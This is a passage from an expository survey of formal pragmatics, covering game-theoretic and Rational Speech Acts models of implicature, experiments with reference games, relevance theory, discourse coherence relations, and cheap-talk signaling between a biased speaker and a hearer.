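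This is close to the first rounds of iterated best response. *Interpretation of optimal signals* derives it from that model, using a purely hypothetical naive hearer.

The speaker has to know which action is best. If the passer-by might not know whether the garage is open, mentioning it no longer implies that it is. The literal content also has to be enough to make the driver go. With the payoffs above, the driver goes only if the chance of petrol is greater than 1 in 11. Below that, a driver who takes the remark literally does nothing. Doing nothing is the right choice only if the garage has no petrol, so the model predicts that the remark conveys that there is none. This prediction is wrong, because a driver who breaks down at three in the morning and hears of a garage would more naturally conclude that it stays open all night. Benz and Stevens (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Approaches to Pragmatics*,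 avoid the threshold by assuming that the driver would otherwise search the town at random. A known garage is then the better place to start, however likely it is to be open.

Another of their examples is harder for the model. An employee asks a secretary where to collect bus tickets for a staff excursion, and the secretary answers, "Ms. Müller is sitting in office 2.07." The employee concludes that Ms. Müller has the tickets. A driver who saw a garage on a map might well go there, but nobody who read Ms. Müller's office number in a staff list would go to her office for bus tickets. Because the literal content doesn't lead to the right action, the hearer can't work backwards from that action to the unstated link.

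Benz and Stevens suggest that the employee treats the answer as a shortened version of a complete one. If Ms. Müller or Mr. Schmidt might have the tickets, and either might be in office 2.07 or 3.11, there are four complete answers. Only one, "Ms. Müller has the bus tickets; she is sitting in office 2.07", contains the secretary's words.

### Short sentences and their longer rivals

Prashant Parikh also compares what the speaker said with fuller versions, but in his models the speaker chooses the shorter wording to save effort. He calls these models games of partial information because the hearer knows the sentence but not which of its meanings the speaker intends.

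One of Parikh's examples is "Every ten minutes, a man gets mugged in New York." This normally means that there is a new victim each time, but it could mean that the same man is mugged each time. The speaker could make either meaning explicit with a longer sentence. In Benz and Stevens's version, the first meaning has a probability of 0.95, being understood is worth 1, and using a longer sentence reduces the speaker's payoff by 0.1. If the speaker uses the short sentence for a new victim each time and a longer one for the same man, the speaker's average payoff is 0.995. The reverse arrangement is also an equilibrium, but its average payoff is 0.905. Parikh assumes that speaker and hearer settle on the equilibrium with the higher payoff, as in the example of the sheriff's death.

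"Max fell. John pushed him" fits the same pattern. The speaker could instead use a longer version, either "Max fell because John pushed him" or "Max fell, and then John pushed him." If a push is more likely to come before a fall than after it, the better equilibrium gives the short version the causal meaning, and a speaker who means the other order has to use the "and then" version.

A longer sentence guarantees the speaker a payoff of 0.9, so the short version is worth the risk only if the speaker is more than 90% sure that the hearer will understand it. Clark (2013), in *Trust and Risk in Games of Partial Information*, calls the method for solving these games "murky" and proposes another that depends on how much the players trust each other and how much risk they will accept.

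Benz and Stevens give a case in which Parikh's model predicts an interpretation that the hearer wouldn't actually reach. John sees two doctors, A and B, and sees A more often. Someone tells you that John has a doctor's appointment at four and wants you to pick him up afterwards. Naming the doctor would take a few more words, so by Parikh's reasoning the short message should mean doctor A. But you would ask which doctor. If asking lowers your payoff by 0.02 and waiting at the wrong practice loses the whole payoff of 1, you should ask unless you are at least 98% sure. Parikh's model doesn't let the hearer ask. The problem doesn't show up in the original example only because hardly anyone would seriously consider the second meaning.

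Games of partial information have also lost favour because they identify the best equilibrium without explaining how two people would reason their way to it. The hearer in Parikh's model must start with a list of possible meanings. For "Max fell. John pushed him" the list is short, but it isn't obvious how a driver who hears about a garage would think to include "it has petrol".

### Which question is the speaker answering?

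A hearer can narrow the possibilities by working out what question a remark addresses. Linguists call this the question under discussion, whether or not anyone has asked it aloud. In some Rational Speech Acts models, the hearer infers the question and the speaker type together:

S₁(m | t, q) ∝ exp(α × [log H₀(q(t) | m) − C(m)])

H₁(t, q | m) ∝ P(t) × P(q) × S₁(m | t, q)

Here q is a question and q(t) is its true answer when the speaker's type is t. The speaker cares only whether the literal hearer gets that answer right, and doesn't mind if the hearer is wrong about everything else.

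The model applies to the customer who complains of paying "a million dollars" for a coffee. Suppose the hearer thinks the customer is equally likely to be addressing "What did it cost?" or "Are you annoyed?" Suppose also that four coffees in five cost $5 and the rest cost $20. Paying $5 annoys one customer in ten, paying $20 annoys half, and paying a million would annoy anyone.

A customer who wants to convey the price states the true price. With α at 1 and no utterance costs, an annoyed customer who wants to convey only annoyance gives "$5", "$20" and "a million" weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and so says "a million" 62.5% of the time. The chance that a coffee cost a million is small enough to ignore, so nobody else says it. Hearing "a million" therefore raises the hearer's belief that the customer is annoyed from 18% to nearly 100%, and the belief that the coffee cost $20 from 20% to 56%.

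The modeller has to decide in advance what speakers might care about. In *(RSA)²*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) object that motives are hard to list in general, since someone who calls a blizzard "amazing" weather may be joking, complaining or doing something else. In their model, the hearer instead infers a rhetorical strategy, such as literal speech, irony or exaggeration. Each strategy has its own rule for getting from words to meanings, and the hearer averages the results, weighted by how likely each strategy is. They prove that models based on feelings such as annoyance are a special case of theirs. The modeller now has to supply the rule for irony, although the hearer no longer needs to know why the speaker is being ironic.

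### Does a literal hearer belong in the explanation?

Optimal answers and RSA both start from a hearer who takes words literally. Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, argue that such a hearer has no useful place in Grice's reasoning, where the hearer considers what a cooperative speaker must have meant. They instead propose a probabilistic version of the relevance theory that Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed in the 1980s and 1990s. In relevance theory, a remark is more relevant the more it improves the hearer's picture of the world and the less mental effort it takes. The hearer tries interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first that is as relevant as expected.

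The objection is strongest where the literal meaning tells the hearer almost nothing. If Alan invites Lisa to supper and she says, "No, thanks. I've eaten", she means that she has had supper this evening. Read literally, "I've eaten" is true of anyone who has ever had a meal. In relevance theory, the hearer fills in "supper" and "this evening" while working out that Lisa is giving a reason to decline, and never needs the literal reading. The bus ticket example raises the same difficulty for the literal hearer. Lexical uncertainty, which Bergen and colleagues added to RSA, partly answers the objection by letting hearers adjust word meanings during interpretation. Unger and Buschmeier acknowledge that this is close in spirit to relevance theory.

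In the model's main example, Peter offers Mary coffee and she says, "I don't want to drink energizing drinks at this time of day." The model contains a network of facts about drinks, each with a probability, and a list of the questions Peter wants answered.

| Mary doesn't want... | Before her reply | After her reply |
|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| cola | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| tea | 0.50 | 0.88 |
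| water | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| fruit tea | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Mary's reply answers Peter's question and also lets him work out what else to offer. Relevance theorists call a conclusion like the one about cola a weak implicature, because the hearer has less reason to think the speaker specifically intended it. Some remarks convey little besides weak implicatures. When Flaubert said of the poet Leconte de Lisle, "His ink is pale", he might have meant that the poems lacked contrast, that they would not last, or that the poet's heart wasn't in them. Models in which the hearer must choose one action or one meaning have no obvious way to represent this range of possible meanings.

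Unger and Buschmeier's model chooses between interpretations by measuring how much each changes Peter's probabilities. It first discards any interpretation that leaves his questions unanswered. If two interpretations produce the same change, it discards the one that requires more background facts. It then accepts the remaining interpretation with the largest change. The interpretation in the table scores 2.35. One that adds irrelevant facts about which drinks are hot scores 0.74, so the model rejects it.

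These scores are hard to read as degrees of relevance. Fruit tea contributes 1.46 of the 2.35 and coffee only 0.19, although Peter asked about coffee. The second interpretation scores lower mostly because the added facts raise the probability that Mary doesn't want fruit tea to 0.69. The researchers supply the candidate interpretations and the network of facts by hand, and they model only the hearer. So the model shows that relevance theory can be expressed in probabilities, but it doesn't explain how Peter comes up with the right interpretation.

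### Coherence relations

Other theories start from the ways remarks can fit together. Jerry Hobbs, Andrew Kehler and others proposed that each remark in a coherent conversation or text is linked to another part of it by at least one coherence relation, such as explanation, and that hearers use these relations to settle what the words mean. The theories include different relations, but the number is limited in all of them.

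Asher and Lascarides (2013), in *Strategic conversation*, use a theory of this kind that they had set out in 2003, Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT). Its relations between a question and a reply include these, illustrated with replies to "Is the garage open?":

| Relation | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Answers the question outright | "Yes." |
| Indirect answer | Implies an answer, given what both people believe | "Its lights are on." |
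| Not enough information | Implies that the speaker doesn't know | "I don't know." |
| Correction | Denies something the question takes for granted | "There's no garage here." |
| Plan-correction | Rejects the aim behind the question | "I refuse to answer." |
| Plan-elaboration | Helps the questioner find out, without implying an answer | "You could phone them." |
| Commentary | Comments on the question | "That's an interesting question." |

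A reply can also attach to something earlier in the conversation and simply say more on the same topic, a relation called continuation.

Hearers choose among relations by default rules, which hold normally but have exceptions. Asher and Lascarides write A > B for "if A, then normally B". For replies that aren't direct answers, their rule is roughly:

(β connects to α in some unknown way, and α is a question) > β is an indirect answer to α

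Suppose Justin asks Janet whether she has been seeing her old boyfriend Valentino this past week, and she says, "Valentino has mononucleosis." Her remark connects to his question, so by default it is an indirect answer. An indirect answer has to imply a direct one through beliefs they share. They both know that people tend to avoid someone with an infectious illness, so her remark implies "no".

Defaults can explain how a hearer understands "Max fell. John pushed him" in a similar way. People normally report events in the order they happened, which would put the fall first. But when a remark about a push connects to a remark about a fall, the push normally caused the fall. This second default is more specific, so it overrides the first, and the hearer takes the push as the explanation for the fall. In "Max fell. John helped him up", nothing overrides the first default, so the hearer assumes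 the events happened in the order given.

### Shared goals or norms of discourse?

Asher and Lascarides argue that Justin could not infer "no" from Janet's reply by assuming that she shares his goals. In their reconstruction of Grice, the hearer expects the speaker to adopt the questioner's aim of learning the truth. Justin suspects that Janet has not adopted it, so he should learn no more from her reply than from "I'm six feet tall." Yet he understands her to be saying no, and he would have reason to be angry if he found out that she had seen Valentino. Asher and Lascarides make the same argument about a witness named Bronston, whose indirect answer under questioning led to his trial for perjury. They conclude that the link comes from norms of discourse, which hold whether or not people are cooperating.

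Models of optimal answers face the same problem, because they give speaker and hearer nearly identical payoffs. If Janet only wants Justin to stop asking, she has reason to mention the illness whether or not she has seen Valentino. If Justin knows this, he can't learn from her reply whether she has. That may be a good account of what Justin should believe, but it doesn't explain why he takes her reply as an answer.

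A follower of Grice can say that Justin works out what Janet would have meant if she had been cooperating. Asher and Lascarides object that this doesn't explain how he interprets her in the actual conversation, where he thinks she is uncooperative. The proposal may be better than they allow, because if a speaker can plan a remark by imagining a literal hearer who doesn't exist, a hearer can interpret one by imagining a cooperative speaker. But Justin's anger still needs explaining, since he holds Janet responsible for the answer a cooperative speaker would have meant, and this seems to require a norm.

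Relevance alone doesn't make Janet's remark an answer to Justin's question, because a comment on the question would be relevant too.

Hearers who rely on norms still need to know the speaker's goals, however. The driver in Grice's example says "I am out of petrol", which isn't a question, so the rule about replies to questions doesn't apply directly. Benz treats the passer-by's remark as an answer to the unspoken question "Where can I buy petrol for my car?", which a hearer can only supply by knowing what a stranded driver wants. Even when someone has asked a question aloud, the hearer can only use the default rule as a reason to look for an answer, and still needs knowledge of garages, illnesses and people's plans to find it.

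The default rule also needs a justification. Asher and Lascarides originally based it on Gricean cooperation. They now prefer a game-theoretic explanation that involves politeness and also covers people whose interests conflict. In their simple introductory game, someone who has been asked a question gets 1 for giving an indirect answer and −1 for replying in any other way. If ignoring a question lowers the payoff like this, even an unwilling speaker has a reason to appear to answer it. The norm would then depend on what people want without requiring them to want the same thing.

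## Do people reason the way the models say?

RSA predicts probabilities, which researchers can compare with what people do. Frank and Goodman did this in 2012 with a reference game, in which a speaker has to pick out one of several objects for a hearer. They recruited people online and gave each person one round with three objects. Some played the speaker and bet on which word they would use for a particular object. Others played the hearer and bet on which object a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". A third group bet on an object after getting a word they couldn't understand, which measured how much each object stood out to begin with.

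Scontras and colleagues work through a round with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. Taken literally, "blue" leaves the blue square and the blue circle equally likely. But with α at 1, a speaker who means the circle says "blue" only a third of the time, because "circle" fits nothing else. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time, because "square" is just as ambiguous. The pragmatic hearer therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the circle 0.4. This assumes that both objects stand out equally, and so are equally likely to be mentioned. If the circle is one and a half times as likely to be mentioned as the blue square, the hearer should consider the two equally probable, and if it stands out even more, the hearer should choose the circle.

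The hearers' average bets matched the model's predictions almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. For the speakers the correlation was 0.98.

In 2013 Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller tested Mill's condition that the speaker must know the full facts. In *Knowledge and Implicature*, participants read, for example, that someone had received three letters, had looked inside some or all of them, and reported that "some of the letters" had checks inside. Participants bet on how many of the three contained checks. When the speaker had looked inside all three, they thought two checks more likely than three. When the speaker had looked inside only some, this preference largely disappeared, as RSA predicts.

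### How much of the fit comes from reasoning?

A high correlation is little evidence for a model if a much simpler one does as well, and Frank and Goodman hadn't compared theirs with a simpler one. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, point out that most rounds of the 2012 experiment didn't test reasoning about the speaker. In about a third of them the word fitted only one object, and in another 40% reasoning couldn't settle which object the speaker meant. By their count, about one round in six resembled the example with the blue square. Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, put the figure at one in twelve.

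Sikos and colleagues therefore compared RSA with a baseline hearer who takes words literally and otherwise goes by how much each object stands out. They ran three experiments, again with one round per person. In the crucial rounds, hearers saw a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. A speaker who meant the mitt could have said "mitt", and one who meant the green boot could have said "green", so a hearer told "blue" or "boot" should choose the blue boot. With α at 1 and objects that stand out equally, RSA predicts that 60% of hearers will do so.

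| Experiment | Participants in all roles | Chose the blue boot after "blue" | Chose the blue boot after "boot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,374 | 49% | 46% |
| 2 | 1,440 | 64% | 45% |
| 3 | 811 | 61% | 37% |

In the third experiment, participants had to understand a member of the bomb squad in order to disarm a bomb. They found this more engaging than the ordinary version, but most of them still chose the green boot when they heard "boot". Neither model explains why "blue" worked better than "boot". Sikos and colleagues suggest that people expect a noun, so "blue" alone makes them wonder why the speaker chose it.

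The speakers in the first experiment did much better. Asked to describe the blue mitt, 94% chose "mitt" over "blue", and 90% chose "green" over "boot" for the green boot. People can evidently work out which word is most informative in this setting, but as hearers they seldom assume that the speaker has done so.

Other rounds show how RSA can fit the data for the wrong reason. Suppose there are two identical blue boots and a blue mitt, and the speaker says "blue". A speaker who meant the mitt would have said "mitt", so the hearer should choose one of the boots. But 79% of hearers chose the mitt, which most people also picked when they couldn't understand the word. RSA predicted this only because the researchers had given it those picks as its prior probabilities. In rounds of this kind, the correlation between its predictions and people's choices was 0.92 with the measured priors and −0.99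 without them.

Across all rounds of the first experiment, the baseline's correlation was 0.89 and RSA's was 0.87, a small but statistically significant difference. In the other two experiments neither model was reliably better overall, though RSA did better for colour words in the second. Participants were guessing what somebody wanted to talk about, so the priors may themselves include some reasoning about speakers, but not the reasoning about word choice that RSA adds to the baseline.

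### Do some people reason further than others?

A single round with a stranger gives people little reason to think hard and no chance to improve. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, had 51 hearers and 50 speakers play 66 rounds each, with pictures of monsters and robots. Speakers could send only four messages, for a green monster, a purple monster, a red hat and a blue hat, and had no message for "robot".

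In the simpler of the two kinds of test round, the hearer gets the message "red hat" and sees a robot and a green monster, both wearing red hats. The speaker had no other way to indicate the robot, so the robot is the better guess. This takes only one step of reasoning, because even a speaker who picked true messages at random would always send "red hat" for the robot, but only half the time for the monster.

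The harder rounds take two steps of reasoning. The hearer gets the message "green monster" and sees a green monster in a red hat, another in a blue hat, and a robot in a red hat. A speaker who meant the monster in the blue hat could have sent "blue hat", which fits nothing else. "Red hat" would also have fit the robot, so the speaker probably means the monster in the red hat. The hearer has to assume that the speaker is trying to be informative, because a speaker who chose at random would be equally likely to send "green monster" for either monster.

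The inference from "some" to "not all" needs only one step. In the exam game, a teacher who picks true sentences at random says "some" every time if only some students passed, and half the time if all did, so hearing "some" makes "not all" more likely. Duff and colleagues note that experiments in which people infer "not all" therefore can't show that Grice was right to think hearers assume a cooperative speaker.

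Hearers in Franke and Degen's experiment chose correctly in 77% of the simpler rounds and 57% of the harder ones, where guessing would give about 50%. The predictions of the standard RSA model, in which the hearer reasons two steps, had a correlation of 0.997 with the average choices of hearers and speakers. But when Franke and Degen estimated how each person was reasoning, they classed only about 14% of hearers as two-step reasoners. Speakers were more uniform, with an estimated 84% choosing the message most informative to a literal hearer.

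Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, repeated the hearer's part with 254 people. They replaced the monster pictures with coloured shapes because they had found, in *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning* (2023), that superficial resemblance in the pictures could lead people to the right answer. Hearers now chose correctly in 72% of the simpler rounds and 62% of the harder ones. The proportions in each group also changed.

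| Hearer | Simpler rounds | Harder rounds | Franke and Degen | Mayn and Demberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | guesses | guesses | 30% | 34% |
| One step | solves | guesses | 56% | 26% |
| Two steps (standard RSA) | solves | solves | 14% | 40% |

At the end, Mayn and Demberg also asked people to explain one choice of each kind. Among those who played like two-step hearers and gave a classifiable explanation, 70 of 89 described the right reasoning for both rounds. Among those who played like literal hearers, 45 of 55 said they had guessed both times. The middle group was less consistent, with only 21 of 48 reporting that they reasoned in the simpler round and guessed in the harder one.

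In the one-step model, the hearer compares how many messages a speaker picking at random would have had for each object. Nobody explained a choice this way. When Mayn and Demberg told hearers in an earlier study that the messages came from a simple computer program that picked at random, the hearers took the messages literally instead of making this comparison. The one-step model seems to describe which rounds people can solve, but not how they solve them.

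Some people followed rules that none of the models include. Fifteen participants took "red" to mean the one object that wasn't red, and Mayn and Demberg left them out of the main analysis. Among the 167 people who also took psychological tests, those who did better at logical puzzles and at judging what other people think or feel were more likely to choose correctly. Working memory had no clear effect.

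*Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (2025) compared messages from children and adults, and found that hearers' interpretations depend on how well they think the speaker can reason. This is evidence that hearers consider how speakers choose their messages, even if many do so less often than RSA assumes.

### Can the model fit too much?

Franke and Degen's results also show why α is hard to interpret. When they assumed that all hearers reason alike, the best-fitting value was about 1.6, which suggests quite careless choices. When they allowed for three kinds of hearer, it rose to about 5.9. A low α can therefore come from averaging people who reason carefully with people who guess. With α close to 0, the standard RSA hearer can behave like a literal one, so a good fit at a low value is weak evidence that people reason as the model describes.

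Modellers can also add things for the hearer to infer, such as the speaker's goals and use of words. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, credit such additions with explaining vagueness, hyperbole, irony and metaphor. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, describes a decade of rapid development. A critic can object that with enough additions the model could fit almost any result.

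One reply is to measure as much as possible separately, as Frank and Goodman did with their priors. Another is to use a statistical comparison that penalizes a model for being able to fit results that didn't occur. Franke and Degen did this, and the comparison didn't always favour the more flexible model. For speakers, the data favoured a model in which 95% choose informatively over one that allowed any mixture of types, by about four to one. But with 99% instead of 95%, the data favoured the flexible model by about 250 to one. For hearers, the data overwhelmingly favoured the flexible model, even over a model with 95% two-step reasoners.

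### Who supplies the alternatives?

In a reference game, everyone can see what else the speaker could have said or meant, but in ordinary conversation the modeller has to decide what those alternatives are. Franke and Degen give the example of Jones, who says "I hurt my finger", and Smith, who says "I hurt my toe". We infer that Jones didn't hurt his thumb, because he would have said "thumb". We are much less inclined to infer that Smith didn't hurt his big toe, since "big toe" is a less handy expression. A modeller who lists "thumb" and leaves out "big toe" gets the right result, but has assumed part of the explanation instead of deriving it from the model.

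*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) presents a framework called SAGE, in which language models propose alternative utterances or interpretations and assess them, for instance by judging whether an utterance is true. Fixed rules based on a theory of pragmatics then choose among the alternatives.

They tried this on three tasks. In the first, the program had to describe one object so that a hearer could tell it from the others. A language model proposed descriptions and marked which objects each one fit, and a rule calculated the share of other objects each description excluded. If no description excluded all the other objects, the language model added detail to the best ones, for up to five rounds. In the second task, the program had to derive manner implicatures, such as the inference from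 odd phrasing to odd circumstances. In the third, it interpreted a wider range of implicatures by considering which of Grice's maxims the speaker might have broken, and why.

The programs were highly accurate and often did better than simpler ones. In the first task, Tsvilodub and colleagues scored the program on identifying the object, and in the second, on deriving the implicature that theorists expect. They measured how closely its answers matched the pattern of human responses only in the third. Good overall performance didn't guarantee that every component worked well. The language models were good at proposing alternatives and making intuitive judgments about them, but worse at judging formal or theoretical properties.

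That weakness matters for the symmetry problem, because a program that freely generates alternatives to "some" may well produce "some but not all". A modeller who generates the alternatives automatically doesn't have to list them by hand, but still needs a way to weight them.

### Do prior beliefs matter as much as RSA predicts?

Linguists who favour a grammatical theory object to how RSA uses prior beliefs. In the exam game, even a colleague who expected a full pass moves towards "not all" on hearing "some". In *Exhaustivity and Anti-Exhaustivity in the RSA Framework* (2023), Alexandre Cremers, Ethan Wilcox and Benjamin Spector show that RSA predicts the opposite shift in other cases. "Mary came", as an answer to "Who came?", normally suggests that nobody else did, but RSA can predict that it makes the listener more inclined to think someone else came too.

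Suppose that the hearer knows Mary came to a party and is 90% sure that John came with her. The speaker can say "Mary came", "Only Mary came" or "Mary and John came", and the two longer sentences carry a penalty of 1. If both came, "Mary came" already leaves a literal hearer 90% sure of the truth, so with α at 1 the speaker uses it 71% of the time. If only Mary came, the same sentence leaves the literal hearer just 10% sure of the truth. The speaker then usually says "Only Mary came", and uses "Mary came" 21% of the time. The pragmatic hearer's belief that John came is therefore

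0.9 × 0.71 / (0.9 × 0.71 + 0.1 × 0.21) ≈ 0.97

Hearing "Mary came" has made the hearer more confident that John came too. By Scontras and colleagues' measure, which depends on how the hearer's beliefs shift, the sentence now conveys the opposite of its usual implicature. This can't happen in a grammatical theory, because the sentence means that nobody else came if it contains the silent "only", and otherwise gives the hearer no information about John.

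Cremers and colleagues looked for the reversed implicature in an experiment and found no support for it. Prior beliefs did affect which sentences speakers chose, as RSA predicts. The best-fitting models were versions of RSA that included a grammatical mechanism like the silent "only".

A defender of RSA can avoid the reversal by giving the literal hearer even priors. The speaker then uses "Mary came" equally often in both situations, and the pragmatic hearer stays at 90%. Even priors are a common assumption in reference games, but here the sentence still doesn't convey that John stayed away. Bergen and colleagues' explanation of manner implicatures also stops working, because a speaker who ignores what the hearer already believes has no special reason to use "caused to die" for an unusual killing.

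People do use prior beliefs. In Sikos and colleagues' experiments, hearers relied on them so heavily that they chose the mitt, contrary to the reasoning in RSA. This is compatible with the grammatical critique, on which priors can affect what a hearer ends up believing and whether the hearer reads a silent "only" into the sentence, but don't determine what the sentence means once the "only" is there.

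### A description of averages, or of steps in the head?

RSA describes both the average speaker and most individual speakers in these games quite well. In games with many rounds, its model of the hearer describes the average hearer well, but only a minority of individual hearers. In games with a single round, a model of a literal hearer with the same priors generally does as well as RSA's.

Many proponents of RSA regard it as a theory of what an ideal hearer would conclude, not of how people reach their conclusions. Sikos and colleagues accept that such a theory could fit with how people reason if literal interpretation is a shortcut they take when full reasoning isn't worth the effort. Franke and Degen point out a problem with using what is rational to explain average behaviour. If half of a group seeks risk and the other half avoids it equally, the group is neutral about risk on average,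 but an argument that neutrality is rational wouldn't explain any member's behaviour.

Duff and colleagues try to model the individual steps of a hearer's reasoning. Their simulated hearer starts by looking for an object that fits the message. If several fit, the hearer may look for an object that no other message fits, or for one that no other message would single out. The hearer may also give up and guess. In later rounds, the hearer is more likely to use methods that have led to an answer and less likely to use those that have failed. The simulated hearers differ in how long they persist and how strongly they react to failure.

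This model predicted the choices of Mayn and Demberg's participants better than a mixture of the three hearers in the table above. Duff and colleagues then tested it on 149 new people, who were told after each round whether they had chosen correctly. As predicted, those who spent longer on impossible anagrams before giving up, relative to their time on easy ones, did better in the game. The effect of sensitivity to failure was too weak to be sure of. Success rose from 63% in the first quarter of the experiment to 74% in the last in the simpler rounds, but only from 56% to 59% in the harder rounds.

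Correct answers took about 1.7 seconds when the message fitted only one object, 3.1 seconds in the simpler test rounds and 3.7 in the harder ones. Reasoning about the speaker seems to take extra time. But the model predicted that correct answers would be slightly faster in the harder rounds than in the simpler ones, because more of them would be lucky guesses. It also overestimated how well people would do in the simpler rounds. It is still unclear in what order people try these methods and when they settle for a guess, even in a game with three objects and four messages.

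## How much can a hearer believe when interests differ?

In the reference games, speaker and hearer both won if the hearer chose the right object, so the hearer had no reason to distrust the speaker. In an example from Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996), a job applicant describes her ability to an employer. Neither wants her in a job she can't do, but she would like one somewhat better paid than her ability justifies. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much a speaker with such mixed motives can convey.

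### Why a biased speaker has to be vague

In the simplest version of the model, the applicant's ability t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She knows it and the employer doesn't. She says something, and the employer then gives her a job at some level a. Their payoffs are:

Employer: −(a − t)²

Applicant: −(a − t − b)²

The employer does best if the job's level matches the speaker's ability, and the speaker does best if it is higher by b. Both know the size of this bias. Neither payoff depends directly on what the speaker says, so her words are cheap talk.

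Suppose the bias b is 0.12 and the employer believes any number the applicant gives. If her ability is 0.5, she wants a job at 0.62, so she says "0.62". The employer could subtract 0.12 from every claim, but then she would say "0.74". The same problem arises with any code that reveals exact abilities, because an applicant can get the job she wants by talking like someone 0.12 more able. So no equilibrium reveals exact abilities, however small the bias.

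Farrell and Rabin point out that this argument rules out only precise talk. If the employer sorts applicants into "low" and "high" and gives everyone in each group the same job, a weak applicant can't exaggerate slightly. She has to choose between a job a little below the one she wants and a job far above it, and may prefer the first.

To find where the groups divide, call the boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to 1. An employer who knows only that an applicant is in the interval from tⱼ₋₁ to tⱼ gives her the job in the middle, aⱼ = (tⱼ₋₁ + tⱼ)/2. An applicant exactly on the boundary tⱼ must be indifferent between the jobs on either side, or applicants close to her would switch groups. The job she wants, tⱼ + b, must therefore be halfway between the two:

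tⱼ + b = (aⱼ + aⱼ₊₁)/2 = (tⱼ₋₁ + 2tⱼ + tⱼ₊₁)/4

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives:

tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ = (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before. With b at 0.12, the difference is 0.48. If there are two intervals and the first has length x, then x + (x + 0.48) = 1, so x is 0.26. The employer gives the low group a job at 0.13 and the high group a job at 0.63. An applicant with an ability of 0.2 wants 0.32, which is closer to 0.13, so she honestly says "low". A third interval won't fit, because the second and third would have to be at least 0.48 and 0.96 long.

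With b at 0.08, each interval is 0.32 longer than the last and there is just enough room for three. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, who use the model to test language models, give these figures for the two cases:

| | b = 0.12 | b = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 0.26, 0.26 to 1 | 0 to 0.013, 0.013 to 0.347, 0.347 to 1 |
| Jobs | 0.13, 0.63 | 0.007, 0.180, 0.673 |
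| Employer's average loss | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| Applicant's average loss | 0.050 | 0.033 |

If the applicant conveyed nothing, the employer would give everyone a job at 0.5 and lose 0.083 on average. Once b reaches 0.25, the employer can do no better than this, because even two intervals are no longer possible.

In Grice's example, someone who says that a friend lives "somewhere in the South of France" is vague because they don't know the town. The applicant knows her ability exactly, but she is vague because the employer wouldn't believe anything more precise. The bias b also makes "high" less informative. The word covers abilities above 0.26 when b is 0.12, and above 0.10 when b is 0.2.

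This hurts the applicant too. When b is 0.12, she would lose only 0.014 on average if she could commit in advance to stating her exact ability. But once she knows her ability, she wants to exaggerate it, and the employer knows that.

Crawford and Sobel prove that under fairly general assumptions every equilibrium divides the states into intervals in this way. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist. There are usually several equilibria. With b at 0.08, the applicant could also use only two intervals, divided at 0.34, or convey nothing. Before she learns her ability, she and the employer both prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, though here the third interval reduces the employer's average loss only from 0.027 to 0.026.

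The model determines which applicants say the same thing, but not what they say. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*, note that everyone in the top group might claim an ability of exactly 1. Almost all of them would be lying, but an employer who knew this would still choose the right job for the group as a whole.

### When is a message credible?

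Like the exam game, the applicant's game has equilibria in which words have swapped meanings or no meaning. Farrell and Rabin don't think people who share a language would settle on these. They think a hearer starts with the usual meaning and then asks why the speaker would want them to believe it.

A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the hearer to believe it when it is true and only then. Suppose able applicants prefer a demanding job, while weak applicants would find it overwhelming and prefer an easy one. "My ability is high" is then self-signaling, and the employer can believe it. If the demanding job is so well paid that every applicant wants it, the employer learns nothing from the same words.

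*iterated beer response* (2008), a blog post by a co-author of Franke's, gives a simpler pair of examples. You can believe me if I say "I owe you money", because I wouldn't want you to think so if it were false. But I would be happy for you to believe "You owe me money" whether or not it was true. The first message shows that self-signaling is a strict requirement. A selfish debtor doesn't want you to know about the debt, so the message isn't self-signaling, yet you would be right to believe it.

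What a speaker wants the hearer to believe can also depend on what the hearer would think otherwise. Blume and colleagues describe a game that shows this, and we can adapt it to the applicant. The first number in each cell is her payoff and the second is the employer's.

| Applicant | Hard job | Easy job | Middle job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Less able | 1, 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

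The two types are equally likely. Without further information, the employer offers the middle job because it is worth 2, while each of the others averages 1.5. In every equilibrium of this game, the applicant gets the middle job whatever she says.

Farrell's 1993 test starts from an equilibrium and asks which types of speaker would gain if the hearer believed a new message. The message is credible if those types are exactly the ones it describes. Here, an able applicant who says "I'm able" would get 3 instead of 2, and a less able one would get 1 instead of 2. The message passes the test, so by Farrell's reasoning the equilibrium should collapse, even though the game has no other equilibrium.

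But if the employer believes "I'm able", a less able applicant has a reason to say it too. If she doesn't, the employer will infer that she is less able and give her the easy job, which has a payoff of −1 for her, whereas claiming to be able would get her 1. If everyone makes the claim, the employer goes back to offering the middle job.

Rabin's 1990 test accounts for such imitators and doesn't need a starting equilibrium. Roughly, a hearer should believe a message if believing it gives the types it describes their best possible outcome, and if the hearer's response would still be right when other types that might want to send the message also did. "I'm able" fails because the employer prefers the middle job if both types say it. If more than two-thirds of applicants were able, the hard job would still be the best choice and the message would pass, even though some who said it would be lying.

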